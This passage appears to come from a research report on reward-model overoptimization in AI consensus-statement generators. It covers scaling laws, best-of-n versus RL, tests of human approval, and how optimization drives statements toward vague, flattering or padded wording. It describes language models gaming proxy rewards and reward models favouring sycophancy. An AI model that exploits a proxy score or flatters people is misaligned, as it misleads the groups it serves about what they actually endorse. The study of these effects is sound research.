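The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and the starting model's average score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

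where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization eats into it. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to extremal failures, since noise of the simple kind could not make the curve turn down.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One of the paper's captions gives the height as $\alpha/2\beta$, which is the position of the peak.) The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at n = 16, the statements would be no better than unselected ones at about n = 4,200. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ with a height of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

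The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). No simple formula fitted the proxy scores well. These scores kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$ while the gold score fell.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimize. A generator can change its style in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score, which adds divergence without adding optimization. A good KL value found using best-of-n selection is therefore not a suitable limit for reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Adding a KL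 penalty did not raise that peak.

Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The size of the generator mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator started from a higher level and gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence against the worry that a better generator would exploit the predictor's weaknesses sooner.

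More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it a lot.

Bakker and colleagues' 10,434 pairs are well above that threshold, but the comparison makes their dataset look better than it is. Their pairs overlap, and their labels come from people who sometimes contradict themselves, whereas Gao and colleagues used a gold model whose labels were always consistent. Organizers of a local consultation who trained their own predictor on a few hundred ratings would have more reason to worry.

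### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their account, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence the optimizer may use. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. More optimization helps until $K$ reaches about $\log M$, and after that only more data can raise the limit.

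The theory behind this assumes that the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the starting model ignores reward, a system that moves $K$ nats from it can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. The data impose a separate limit, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about the rest. If only a fraction $p$ of responses are relevant to the current prompt, the system is in effect picking the best of about $2pM$ candidates and can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons gets within a constant factor of these limits, even when the labels are noisy.

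They tested the formula on a larger version of the gold-model experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried many values of n and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, the proposed formula, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one in $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the proposed formula. With clean labels, the test favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the larger proxies. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones, the fit fell to about 95 or 96%. The experiment shows that returns to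 data diminish very steeply, but the exact curve is less certain.

The fit begins at 600 comparisons, which suggests that the 2,000-comparison threshold may have been specific to the older models that Gao and colleagues used. The fit also implies that room for optimization grows slowly with more data. Ten times as many comparisons as Bakker and colleagues had would raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 12%.

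The theory does not determine n for a consensus generator, because $p$ is unknown and the theory leaves the constants open. Setting $K = \log(pM)$ and converting with the best-of-n formula gives an n of roughly $2.7\,pM$. With 10,434 comparisons, n is about 28,000 if $p = 1$ and about 27 if $p = 0.001$. Nobody knows which value of $p$ is right, because nobody knows how much a rating of a statement about speed limits reveals about statements on house prices.

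Aouad and colleagues also tested reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses according to their proxy scores, and the same formula held. Reweighting imitates an idealized form of reinforcement learning without updating the generator, so it provides little evidence about how training might lead a model to produce new kinds of text. They leave real training and human preferences to future work.

### Training directly on preferences

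A designer might hope to avoid these problems by not using a predictor. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which became popular in 2023, trains the generator directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, and a parameter controls how far the generator may move from the reference model.

Overoptimization still occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used these methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries against ones written by people. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Models with the weakest KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse from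 there. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of their best-of-n curve, had a similar error, so it is better established that win rates rise and then fall than that either formula is right. Rafailov and colleagues also found little relationship between a model's accuracy at ordering preference pairs and the quality of its summaries. A consensus generator trained this way would probably have the same problem, and its designers would no longer have a separate predictor to inspect.

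### What consensus generators have used

Bakker and colleagues optimized lightly, selecting from 16 candidates, or 1.84 nats. Participants agreed somewhat more with the selected statements than with single samples from the same generator. The researchers didn't test other numbers of candidates, so we can't tell whether 4 would have been better or 100 too many. They liken the fine-tuning step in their pipeline to expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that trains a model on its own filtered outputs.

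The Habermas Machine also chooses from 16 candidates in each simulated election. The KL formula doesn't strictly apply, because the winner of an election can depend on which other candidates are present. But no rule for choosing one of 16 samples can produce a KL divergence greater than log 16, or 2.77 nats.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* optimizes much harder, using a beam search that builds a statement one token at a time and keeps the four partial statements that score best for the least satisfied person. Because this applies the predictor to every word, the best-of-n formula can't describe how much optimization takes place. Gao and colleagues listed beam search among the methods they had not studied.

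Beam search averaged 2.87 on egalitarian perplexity, where lower is better, compared with 6.35 for the best of four complete statements. The original Habermas Machine came last with 15.69. Beam search was optimizing the same score that the researchers used to judge it, so its result shows that the search works but is little evidence that people would approve of its statements. Of the systems compared, only the Habermas Machine had a record of winning people's agreement. The researchers suggest that it may have scored badly because a different language model wrote its statements. If so, the score partly measures whether a text sounds like Llama, and a harder search would also favour text that does.

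*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train a consensus writer, but with a different reward. Its 8-billion-parameter model is rewarded for counting who agrees and who disagrees, applying a majority rule, and only then writing the statement. This training is meant to help the model resist instructions that participants hide in their opinions. The model can't overoptimize predicted approval, because nothing in its training predicts approval, but it might still learn a shortcut to its own reward, as Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges.

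### Why the curves do not give a safe n

Designers can't use these results to determine how many candidates are safe for a human group. The peak depends on the predictor, its training data and the generator, and researchers in the gold-model experiments found it from the gold scores, which a consultation doesn't have. Its organizers would have to ask people to rate statements chosen at several values of n, and the answer would hold only for that system and similar questions.

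The published curves are also averages over many prompts, so they can hide many jumps in the scores for individual questions, and a group cares about only one question. Gao and colleagues show the winning answers to a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as n increases. With 10 candidates, the winner is "A sponge". From 100 to 1,000, it is a description of a tornado, which has a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. At 30,000, it is a pothole, which has a higher gold score than the sponge.

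The pothole also illustrates a problem with the gold standard, because the gold model scores it above the sponge, which most people would say is the right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also note that reward models may make correlated errors, in which case a proxy could agree with a gold model more than it would with people. Endorsement in real groups could therefore peak earlier than the curves suggest.

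A designer who doesn't know which example is closer to the truth still has reason to err toward fewer candidates, because searching less gives up little. In the noise-only example, doubling the candidates from 16 to 32 adds about 0.11 points, less than 2% of the 7-point scale's range. In the exploit example, the same change lowers approval from 0.76 to 0.66, a tenth of its scale. Halving the candidates from 16 to 8 lowers the score by 0.12 points in the first example and raises approval to 0.82 in the second.

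## Comparing predicted with actual approval

The designers of a consensus generator can find the value of n at which actual approval peaks only by asking people to rate statements selected at several values of n and comparing the ratings with the predicted scores. New participants, whose ratings did not train the predictor, write their opinions on a question. The generator writes 256 candidate statements from those opinions, and the predictor scores them all. For n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, the software picks the highest-scoring statement among the first n candidates. Participants rate these five statements in random order, without knowing how the software chose each one. The generator, the question, the opinions and the rule for combining scores stay the same, so any consistent difference in the ratings comes from n.

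Drawing all five statements from one pool can reduce the number of ratings needed. The best of the first 64 candidates has a one-in-four chance of being among the first 16, in which case the same statement is selected at both values of n and needs only one rating. Bakker and colleagues allowed about a minute per statement, so rating would take at most about five minutes per question.

All five statements should also reach participants at the same stage of the session. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found that participants preferred the Habermas Machine's revised statement to its first one 64 to 68% of the time. But participants saw the revision later, after working on a critique, and that alone might have made them like it more. So the researchers ran another experiment with 245 new participants. Everyone wrote critiques,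 but some of the statements they then rated came from a version of the system that had not received the critiques. The statements that used the critiques still ranked higher.

### Putting the score on the rating scale

A predictor trained on pairwise comparisons gives scores in log-odds, and adding a constant to all of one person's scores doesn't change how well they fit the training data. The scores and the ratings from 1 to 7 therefore need a common scale before they can be plotted together.

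Subtracting the average score of all 256 candidates for the same group and question removes the constants and shows how far the selected statement scores above a typical candidate. To convert this difference into rating points, the designers can ask a separate set of groups to rate several randomly chosen statements per question, then fit a line relating differences in a group's average score to differences in its average rating. If the line has a slope of 0.4, a selected statement that scores 2 units above the typical candidate has a predicted gain of 0.8 points. Its actual gain is its rating minus the rating of the n = 1 statement. The line should use group averages because the system selects statements by their group average score. Errors about individuals partly cancel in an average, so a line fitted to single ratings can be too flat.

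This conversion already allows for ordinary noise. In the earlier noise-only example, selecting from 16 candidates raised predicted approval by 1.25 points and actual approval by 0.62. A line fitted to random statements would have a slope of one half, so it would correctly predict the 0.62. If actual approval still falls short after the conversion, the predictor is probably less reliable for the statements it ranks first than for random ones, which is a worse problem than noise. The designers should not refit the line to the selected statements, because that would hide the shortfall.

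A straight line may fit badly. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, compare three flexible alternatives: averages within bands of similar scores, a spline (a smooth curve), and isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. Isotonic regression did well in their tests, but it is a poor choice for detecting overoptimization because it cannot show actual approval falling as predicted approval rises. All three methods also have little data at the highest scores. The best of 256 candidates outscores 99.6% of random statements on average, so a sample of 500 random statements would contain only about two that score as high.

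### How many ratings the test needs

Suppose the designers want to detect a difference of 0.2 points between two values of n, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If all the ratings are independent, the number needed for each value of n is

$$m = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 1.5^2}{0.2^2} \approx 880$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

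Ratings from the same group are not independent, because everyone in the group reads the same statement. With $g$ people per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between their ratings, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of $1+(g-1)\rho$. For groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the test needs about 1,590 ratings from 318 groups for each value of n.

Having the same people rate every statement brings the required sample size back down, because generous raters and easy questions then affect all values of n equally. If one person's ratings of two statements on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the required sample size halves. The test would then need about 160 groups answering one question each, or 40 groups answering four, if the four questions count as independent. Forty groups would be about 200 people, which is manageable for a research team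 but a lot for a town council.

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many ratings. In the noise-only example, going from 16 candidates to 32 adds 0.11 points, and detecting that would take about 2,900 independent ratings for each value of n. Going from 16 to 256 adds nearly 0.4 points, which can be detected with only about 240 ratings for each value. The values of n should therefore be far apart, even though this locates the peak less precisely.

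### Results from consensus generators

Bakker and colleagues compared their full system, which selects from 16 candidates, with single samples from the same generator. Participants rated two statements from each without knowing which system had produced them. Because each person gave many ratings and each question received many, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, which allows the effect of each system to vary across people and questions. The model treats the seven points of the rating scale as ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced.

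Selection raised the log-odds of agreement by 0.12 on topics that had appeared in training (standard error 0.047) and by 0.26 on new topics (standard error 0.071). If half of participants would rate a single sample 5 or higher, about 53% would do so for a selected statement on a training topic, and about 56% for one on a new topic. Very roughly, the effects amount to 0.1 and 0.2 points on the 7-point scale. A test with a standard error of 0.047 has 80% power only for coefficients of about 0.13 or more, so the first comparison was barely large enough to detect an effect of 0.12.

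Selection is unlikely to work better on topics the predictor had never seen. The difference between the two coefficients could be due to sampling error, and the experiments also differed in group size, with five members in one and four in the other. Still, the ratings show no sign that the predictor failed on new topics.

Selection had a more visible effect on unanimity. Bakker and colleagues looked at rounds in which group members had disagreed about the proposal before the discussion, and counted how often everyone at least somewhat agreed with a statement. This happened in 40.8% of rounds with the full system and 31.9% with single samples. The rates for two versions of the language model without fine-tuning were 33.8% and 31.6%, so fine-tuning did not increase unanimity until the researchers added selection. However, a round counted if everyone agreed with either of a system's two statements.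 With only one statement from the full system, groups would reach unanimity less often, in somewhere between 20% and 41% of rounds.

#### Selecting for different group objectives

Bakker and colleagues tested three rules for combining scores, which selected the statement with the highest average, the highest minimum or the highest product. They found no reliable difference between the rules. On participants' real ratings, the statements each rule selected did not reliably score higher by that rule than the statements the other rules selected.

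The researchers attribute this to overlap between the objectives, and simple arithmetic supports them. If five people's reactions to a statement are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between their average and lowest ratings is 0.67. If half the variation in each person's reactions is common to the whole group, perhaps because some statements are clearer, the correlation rises to 0.91. Even with a perfect predictor, selecting by the average would then raise the lowest rating about 91% as much as selecting by the minimum. If the shared and individual parts each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the two rules differ by about 0.2 points in the lowest rating when selecting the best of 16 statements. An imperfect predictor would probably make this difference smaller, and the experiment could easily have missed it.

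Errors in the predictor could also produce a null result. The evidence for this is the one comparison that went clearly the wrong way, in which the average rule beat the minimum rule at raising the lowest rating. But the researchers made nine comparisons, one for each pair of rules under each of the three measures. If these were independent and no rule had any effect, there would be a 37% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded chance. (They were not independent, so the true figure is probably lower.)

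Overlap is therefore enough to explain the null result, although predictor error may have contributed. A first step in separating the two explanations could be to count how often the rules select different statements from the same 16 candidates, which requires no ratings. If the selections rarely differ, overlap explains the result. If they often differ, and the predicted minimum is much higher under one rule but the actual minimum is not much higher, predictor error explains it.

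#### Removing the Habermas Machine's predictor

Tessler and colleagues recruited 1,692 people in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 rounds of deliberation. They used these rounds partly for an ablation, a test that removes components of a system to see how much each contributes, in this case the reward model and the supervised fine-tuning. The main article describes the ablation, but the results are in a supplement.

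In the better-known result, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This compares a whole system with a person, so it does not show how much the predictor contributed. A good generator might also have won without any selection. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but saw no significant difference in whether they summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view. Participants can thus endorse statements more highly even when those statements do not represent the group measurably better.

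#### Two points are not a curve

Both studies compare selection with no selection. A gain at n = 16 shows that the predictor is useful, but it is weak evidence of where the peak is. If the best-of-n curve from the gold-model experiments holds for consensus statements, a gain at 16 candidates means only that the peak is above about three candidates. Both systems might be well short of their peaks or well past them.

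Bakker and colleagues also report participants' ratings but not the predicted gains. The predictor was accurate if it predicted a gain of 0.2 points on new topics, but if it predicted a full point, most of what it selected for was error.

### When people's ratings fell

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed early on that human approval can fall as optimization continues. They trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Paid labelers chose the better of two summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summarizer to score well on the reward model. To test stronger optimization, the researchers trained a series of summarizers with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by the posts' authors.

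Researchers can also solve the problem of scale by comparing each text with a fixed reference. A predictor trained on pairs gives the probability that someone prefers one text to another, and researchers can compare this probability directly with the share of people who do. In a consensus study, the reference could be an unselected statement from the same generator.

With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more. As optimization continued, their preference fell further behind the prediction, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with what labelers preferred. The heavily optimized examples that Stiennon and colleagues print come from a summarizer about 250 nats from its starting point. The final models whose summaries labelers preferred to the human-written ones had moved only 14 and 18 nats.

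A large dataset evidently does not make strong optimization safe. The reward model in this experiment had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, more than four times as many as the 2022 consensus predictor.

The researchers also tested whether their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, could still tell good summaries from bad after optimization. They used pairs in which one summarizer had written both texts:

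| Agreement with a labeler's choice | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE (word overlap with a reference summary) | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The larger reward model's accuracy fell by 7 points, but labelers also agreed with one another less. The optimized summaries were probably closer in quality, which would make them harder to choose between. The larger reward model still appears to have done about as well as a person, although the estimate of labelers' agreement after optimization has a large standard error (5.9 points). Anyone who measures a consensus predictor's accuracy at several values of n should have some people rate the statements twice at each value, so that harder choices aren't mistaken for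 a failing predictor.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 candidates. At the same average reward, labelers judged the best-of-n summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues later found much the same using a gold model instead of human labelers. Predicted gain would be a more sensible horizontal axis than KL divergence for comparing the two methods on one graph.

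Approval is easier to predict for summaries than for consensus statements. The labelers had training in what counts as a good summary and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. A consensus predictor has to learn a different standard for each participant from a single paragraph, so actual approval could start to fall with less optimization.

### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

Testing five values of n is expensive. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues published PACE, a method for forecasting whether a predictor is worth using before running such a test. It needs a few hundred texts, each with a predictor score and at least two human ratings.

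PACE considers a smoother kind of selection than best-of-n. Instead of keeping only the best text, it gives each one a weight proportional to $e^{tr}$, where $r$ is its score. At $t=0$ all the texts count equally, and as $t$ grows, the high-scoring ones count more. For any given KL divergence, no other weighting achieves a higher average score, so this is what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. The average human rating then rises by approximately

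$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd$$

where $d$ is the KL divergence in nats. (Gao and colleagues used $d$ for its square root.) The coefficients are

$$A = \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}[\bar J Z], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[\bar J Z^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[\bar J Z]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3]$$

Here $\bar J$ is a text's human rating minus the average rating, and $Z$ is its predictor score in standard deviations from the mean.

$A$ measures how strongly ratings rise with the score. It equals $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation between ratings and scores times the standard deviation of the ratings. $B$ measures the curvature of the gain. Its first term is negative when texts with unusually high or low scores have below-average ratings, and its second term corrects for skew in the scores. If $A$ is positive and $B$ is negative, the gain starts to level off. In the noise-only example, $A$ is 0.5 and $B$ is zero, so optimizing by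 0.10 nats should raise approval by 0.16 points.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on existing collections of rated texts. They estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the texts, forecast the gain on the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. In three of the four main tests, they used one person's ratings as the predictor and the other raters' average as the truth. In the fourth, the predictor was GPT-4o. The table gives the results at 0.10 nats, in each dataset's own rating units.

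| Texts and predictor | Average real gain | Average error with A only | Average error with A and B | Error with A and B, as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 8% |
| Translations, human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 | 10% |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 4% |
| News summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 17% |

These forecasts are good, but their relative error is largest in the test that most resembles a consensus generator, where a model predicts people's ratings. Isotonic regression did about as well as PACE when given the same data.

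$B$ is much harder to estimate than $A$. Depending on the dataset, between a quarter and a half of the intervals for $B$ included zero, so it was often unclear whether the gain was bending at all. More ratings per text help. On the news summaries, a second expert rating cut the average error in $B$ from 0.062 to 0.043, though adding one to each of 300 texts requires 300 extra judgments.

PACE treats disagreement between raters as noise around one true quality, but two participants who disagree about a statement on speed limits may both be reporting their views accurately. Estimating the noise for a consensus generator would therefore require the same group to rate the same statement twice. Bakker and colleagues already had participants do this to catch careless answers, so such data are not hard to collect.

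None of the four tests trained a model or generated new text. In one further experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a small language model with DPO and used a second reward model in place of human raters. The actual gain was about half what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL divergence. The forecast's average error was 0.017, compared with 0.021 for simply predicting no gain. On this evidence, PACE is of little use for predicting how much actual training will achieve.

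The narrow range over which the forecasts were checked is a bigger obstacle for consensus generators. Choi and colleagues checked their main forecasts up to 0.10 nats, but selecting the better of two candidates already reaches 0.19. Only four of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined fell within the range. A system could stay within it by selecting the better of two statements three times out of four and delivering a random one otherwise. Selecting the best of 16 candidates reaches 1.84 nats, about 18 times the limit.

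Extending the formula beyond that range would be risky, as Gans's example with three possible outputs shows. There $A$ is 0.19 and $B$ is −0.008. At 0.10 nats, the formula predicts a gain of 0.061, close to the true gain of 0.059. But it puts the peak at about 140 nats, when the divergence in this example cannot exceed 3.91 nats and actual approval at that limit is far below its starting value. The exploit makes up only 2% of the generator's output, so it barely affects averages over ordinary statements, however many ratings are collected. PACE can show whether a predictor is worth optimizing lightly, but designers choosing between 16 and 100 candidates still need people to rate the statements each option would select.

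## Detecting drift toward hedged, flattering or padded statements

Designers can read the selected statements without paying for ratings, and a predictor's mistakes may show in the wording before anyone has rated it. Hedging is qualified or general wording that commits the group to little. Flattery praises the participants or repeats their own views back to them, and padding adds words without adding content. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, count verbosity and sycophancy (the usual term for flattery and excessive agreement in language models) among the surface features that optimization amplifies.

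### Why a predictor might favour such wording

The initial reason to expect hedging is theoretical. Suppose one participant wants a 20 mph limit in every town and another strongly opposes it. A statement recommending the limit might have predicted ratings of 7 and 2. A statement that limits should "suit local conditions" gives neither much to object to and might have ratings of 5 and 5. The vague statement wins on the average, 5 to 4.5, and by a wider margin under the Rawlsian rule, 5 to 2.

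Each additional proposal makes it more likely that someone will object. If each person objects to each proposal with probability 0.1, independently across people and proposals, the probability that no one in a group of $m$ people objects to any of $k$ proposals is $0.9^{km}$. For five people, that is 59% with one proposal and 21% with three. For a thousand people, it is practically zero even with one.

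Uncertainty about individuals has a similar effect. If someone's paragraph leaves it unclear whether they would rate a proposal 7 or 2, the predictor will output about 4.5, and the proposal will lose to a platitude with a predicted rating of 5. This can happen even in a group where everyone would have rated the proposal 7.

Flattery has a different source. The predictor takes a person's opinion as input alongside the statement, and it was trained on the preferences of people who probably favored statements that included their own points. Repeating someone's phrases therefore easily raises the predicted endorsement. A statement for several people can't endorse opposite views, but it can describe everyone's concerns as important, and a longer statement has room to repeat more of them.

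Participants' ratings will reveal the endorsement predictor's preference for hedged, flattering or padded statements only if participants don't share that preference. If they do, evaluators will have to read the statement itself to see that it says little.

### Whether vague statements win more support

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested the first part of this argument in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They expected ambiguous statements to attract broader support because people can agree on the wording and postpone their dispute about what it means in practice.

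Their measure, DELTA, defines ambiguity as disagreement about how a text applies to concrete cases. Each rater answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the text permits a case and whether it prohibits it. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the two answers $q$ and $q'$ combine into a single judgment $x = (q + 1 - q')/2$. If $\bar{x}$ is the average judgment of all raters, the disagreement on that case is

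$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

which is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when the raters split evenly. A text's DELTA score is the average of $d$ over many cases. Suppose the case is a council cutting the limit outside a school to 20 mph. If nine of ten raters think a statement permits this and one thinks it prohibits it, $d$ is 0.36. If the split is six to four, it is 0.96.

Collecting these judgments from people would be slow, so Dong and colleagues mostly used language models to write the cases and rate them, typically with 30 simulated raters and up to 60 cases. They also ran the exercise with people in one domain, university policies on speech, and the simulated scores correlated substantially with the human ones. DELTA also identified texts that sounded decisive but left cases unsettled, while directly asking a language model how ambiguous a text was did not identify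 them.

They applied the measure to statements from the Habermas Machine and from Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's comments. Contrary to expectation, more ambiguous statements did not have broader support. Ambiguity seemed to soften strong agreement without winning over opponents. In the 20 mph limit example, the vague statement's real ratings would then be closer to 5 and 2 than to 5 and 5, and it would lose to the proposal.

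This is a correlation across existing statements, which differ in much besides ambiguity, and errors by the simulated raters would push any correlation toward zero, so a small benefit from vagueness could have gone undetected. Still, it is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that people like vague statements less than the argument assumes. Language models may overrate them. Boehmer and colleagues had to correct GPT-4o's predictions because language models rated short, generic statements too favourably. If an endorsement predictor has the same weakness, hedging will raise predicted approval without changing actual approval.

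### What reward models reward

Better evidence on what reward models favour comes from general chatbot answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they built 100 counterfactual pairs of answers to the same question that differ mainly in that feature.

For each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The pair consisted of these two rewrites, because using the original answer would have mixed up the effect of the feature with the effect of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

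They call an answer vague when it touches on many aspects without detail. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being without explaining any of them. A consensus statement that gives each participant's concern half a sentence would look much like the vague answer.

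Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models and three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on slightly more than 50% of pairs for both vagueness and jargon. These models picked the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. Averaged over the five features, their choices differed from the majority's 39.4% of the time.

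People chose the flattering answer about half the time, while language-model judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. Reward models chose it at a rate similar to people's, and slightly lower, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, so they often chose flattery in different cases than people did.

The contrast suggests that a system that prompts a general language model to predict approval, as several newer consensus generators do, may have more trouble with flattery than one that trains a predictor on ratings. Both kinds seem vulnerable to vagueness, which the judges also favoured much more than people did.

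All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference data, which may be part of the problem. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. These preferences are modest, but the models relied on the features much more heavily. On the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

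The vagueness result is of limited use to designers of consensus generators for two reasons. The questions were scientific (78 were research queries about language processing and 22 were made up in the same style), and the researchers judged the answers themselves because the topics needed expertise. Experts want detail when they read about a technical subject, but detail may be what a participant objects to in a group statement. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with consensus statements, though it would be easy to rewrite statements to be more and less specific and ask the group to rate both versions.

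#### Training the preference away

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with extra training data. They took comparisons in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the answer that people had rejected. They trained the reward model on new pairs that ranked the answer people had preferred above the altered one, which teaches the model that the feature doesn't earn a higher score.

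The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, though the drop for length is well within the margin of error. Disagreement on sycophancy rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%. That could also be chance, but the researchers attribute it to overcorrection, since the models had already favoured flattery a little less than people did. Fixing one feature can shift the problem to another. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

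The same method could work for an endorsement predictor, but it labels the vaguer answer as worse without anyone rating the altered answers. That label is usually right for a factual question. For a group statement, it would train the predictor on the designers' view of vagueness rather than the participants'. Designers should at least have participants rate a sample of the altered pairs first.

### Flattery without predictor error

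Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimization can increase flattery even when the predictor fits people's preferences perfectly.

Their result covers any feature of a text. Let $g$ be 1 if a statement has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $u$ again be the share of the generator's output that scores below it. Best-of-n selection then changes the proportion of statements with the feature by

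$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,u^{n-1}\big)$$

where the covariance is over the generator's ordinary output. Because $u^{n-1}$ is close to zero except for high-scoring statements when $n$ is large, what counts is how common the feature is near the top. Idealized reinforcement learning obeys a similar formula, with the exponential weight from PACE in place of $u^{n-1}$.

Suppose a fifth of a generator's statements flatter the group, and the share rises evenly from zero among the lowest-scoring statements to 40% among the highest. Selecting the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates then gives a flattering statement with probability $0.4\,n/(n+1)$. That is 20% with one candidate, 32% with four and 38% with 16. Most of the increase comes from the first four candidates, and going from 16 to a hundred would add less than two points. If flattery were common only among the top 1% of statements, the increase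 would appear only with many more candidates.

Designers can check for this drift without human ratings. They need a large sample of candidate statements, a predicted score for each, and a count of the flattering or hedged ones at each score level. Comparing average scores can miss the drift, because flattering statements can score lower than others on average and still be overrepresented among the top-scoring candidates.

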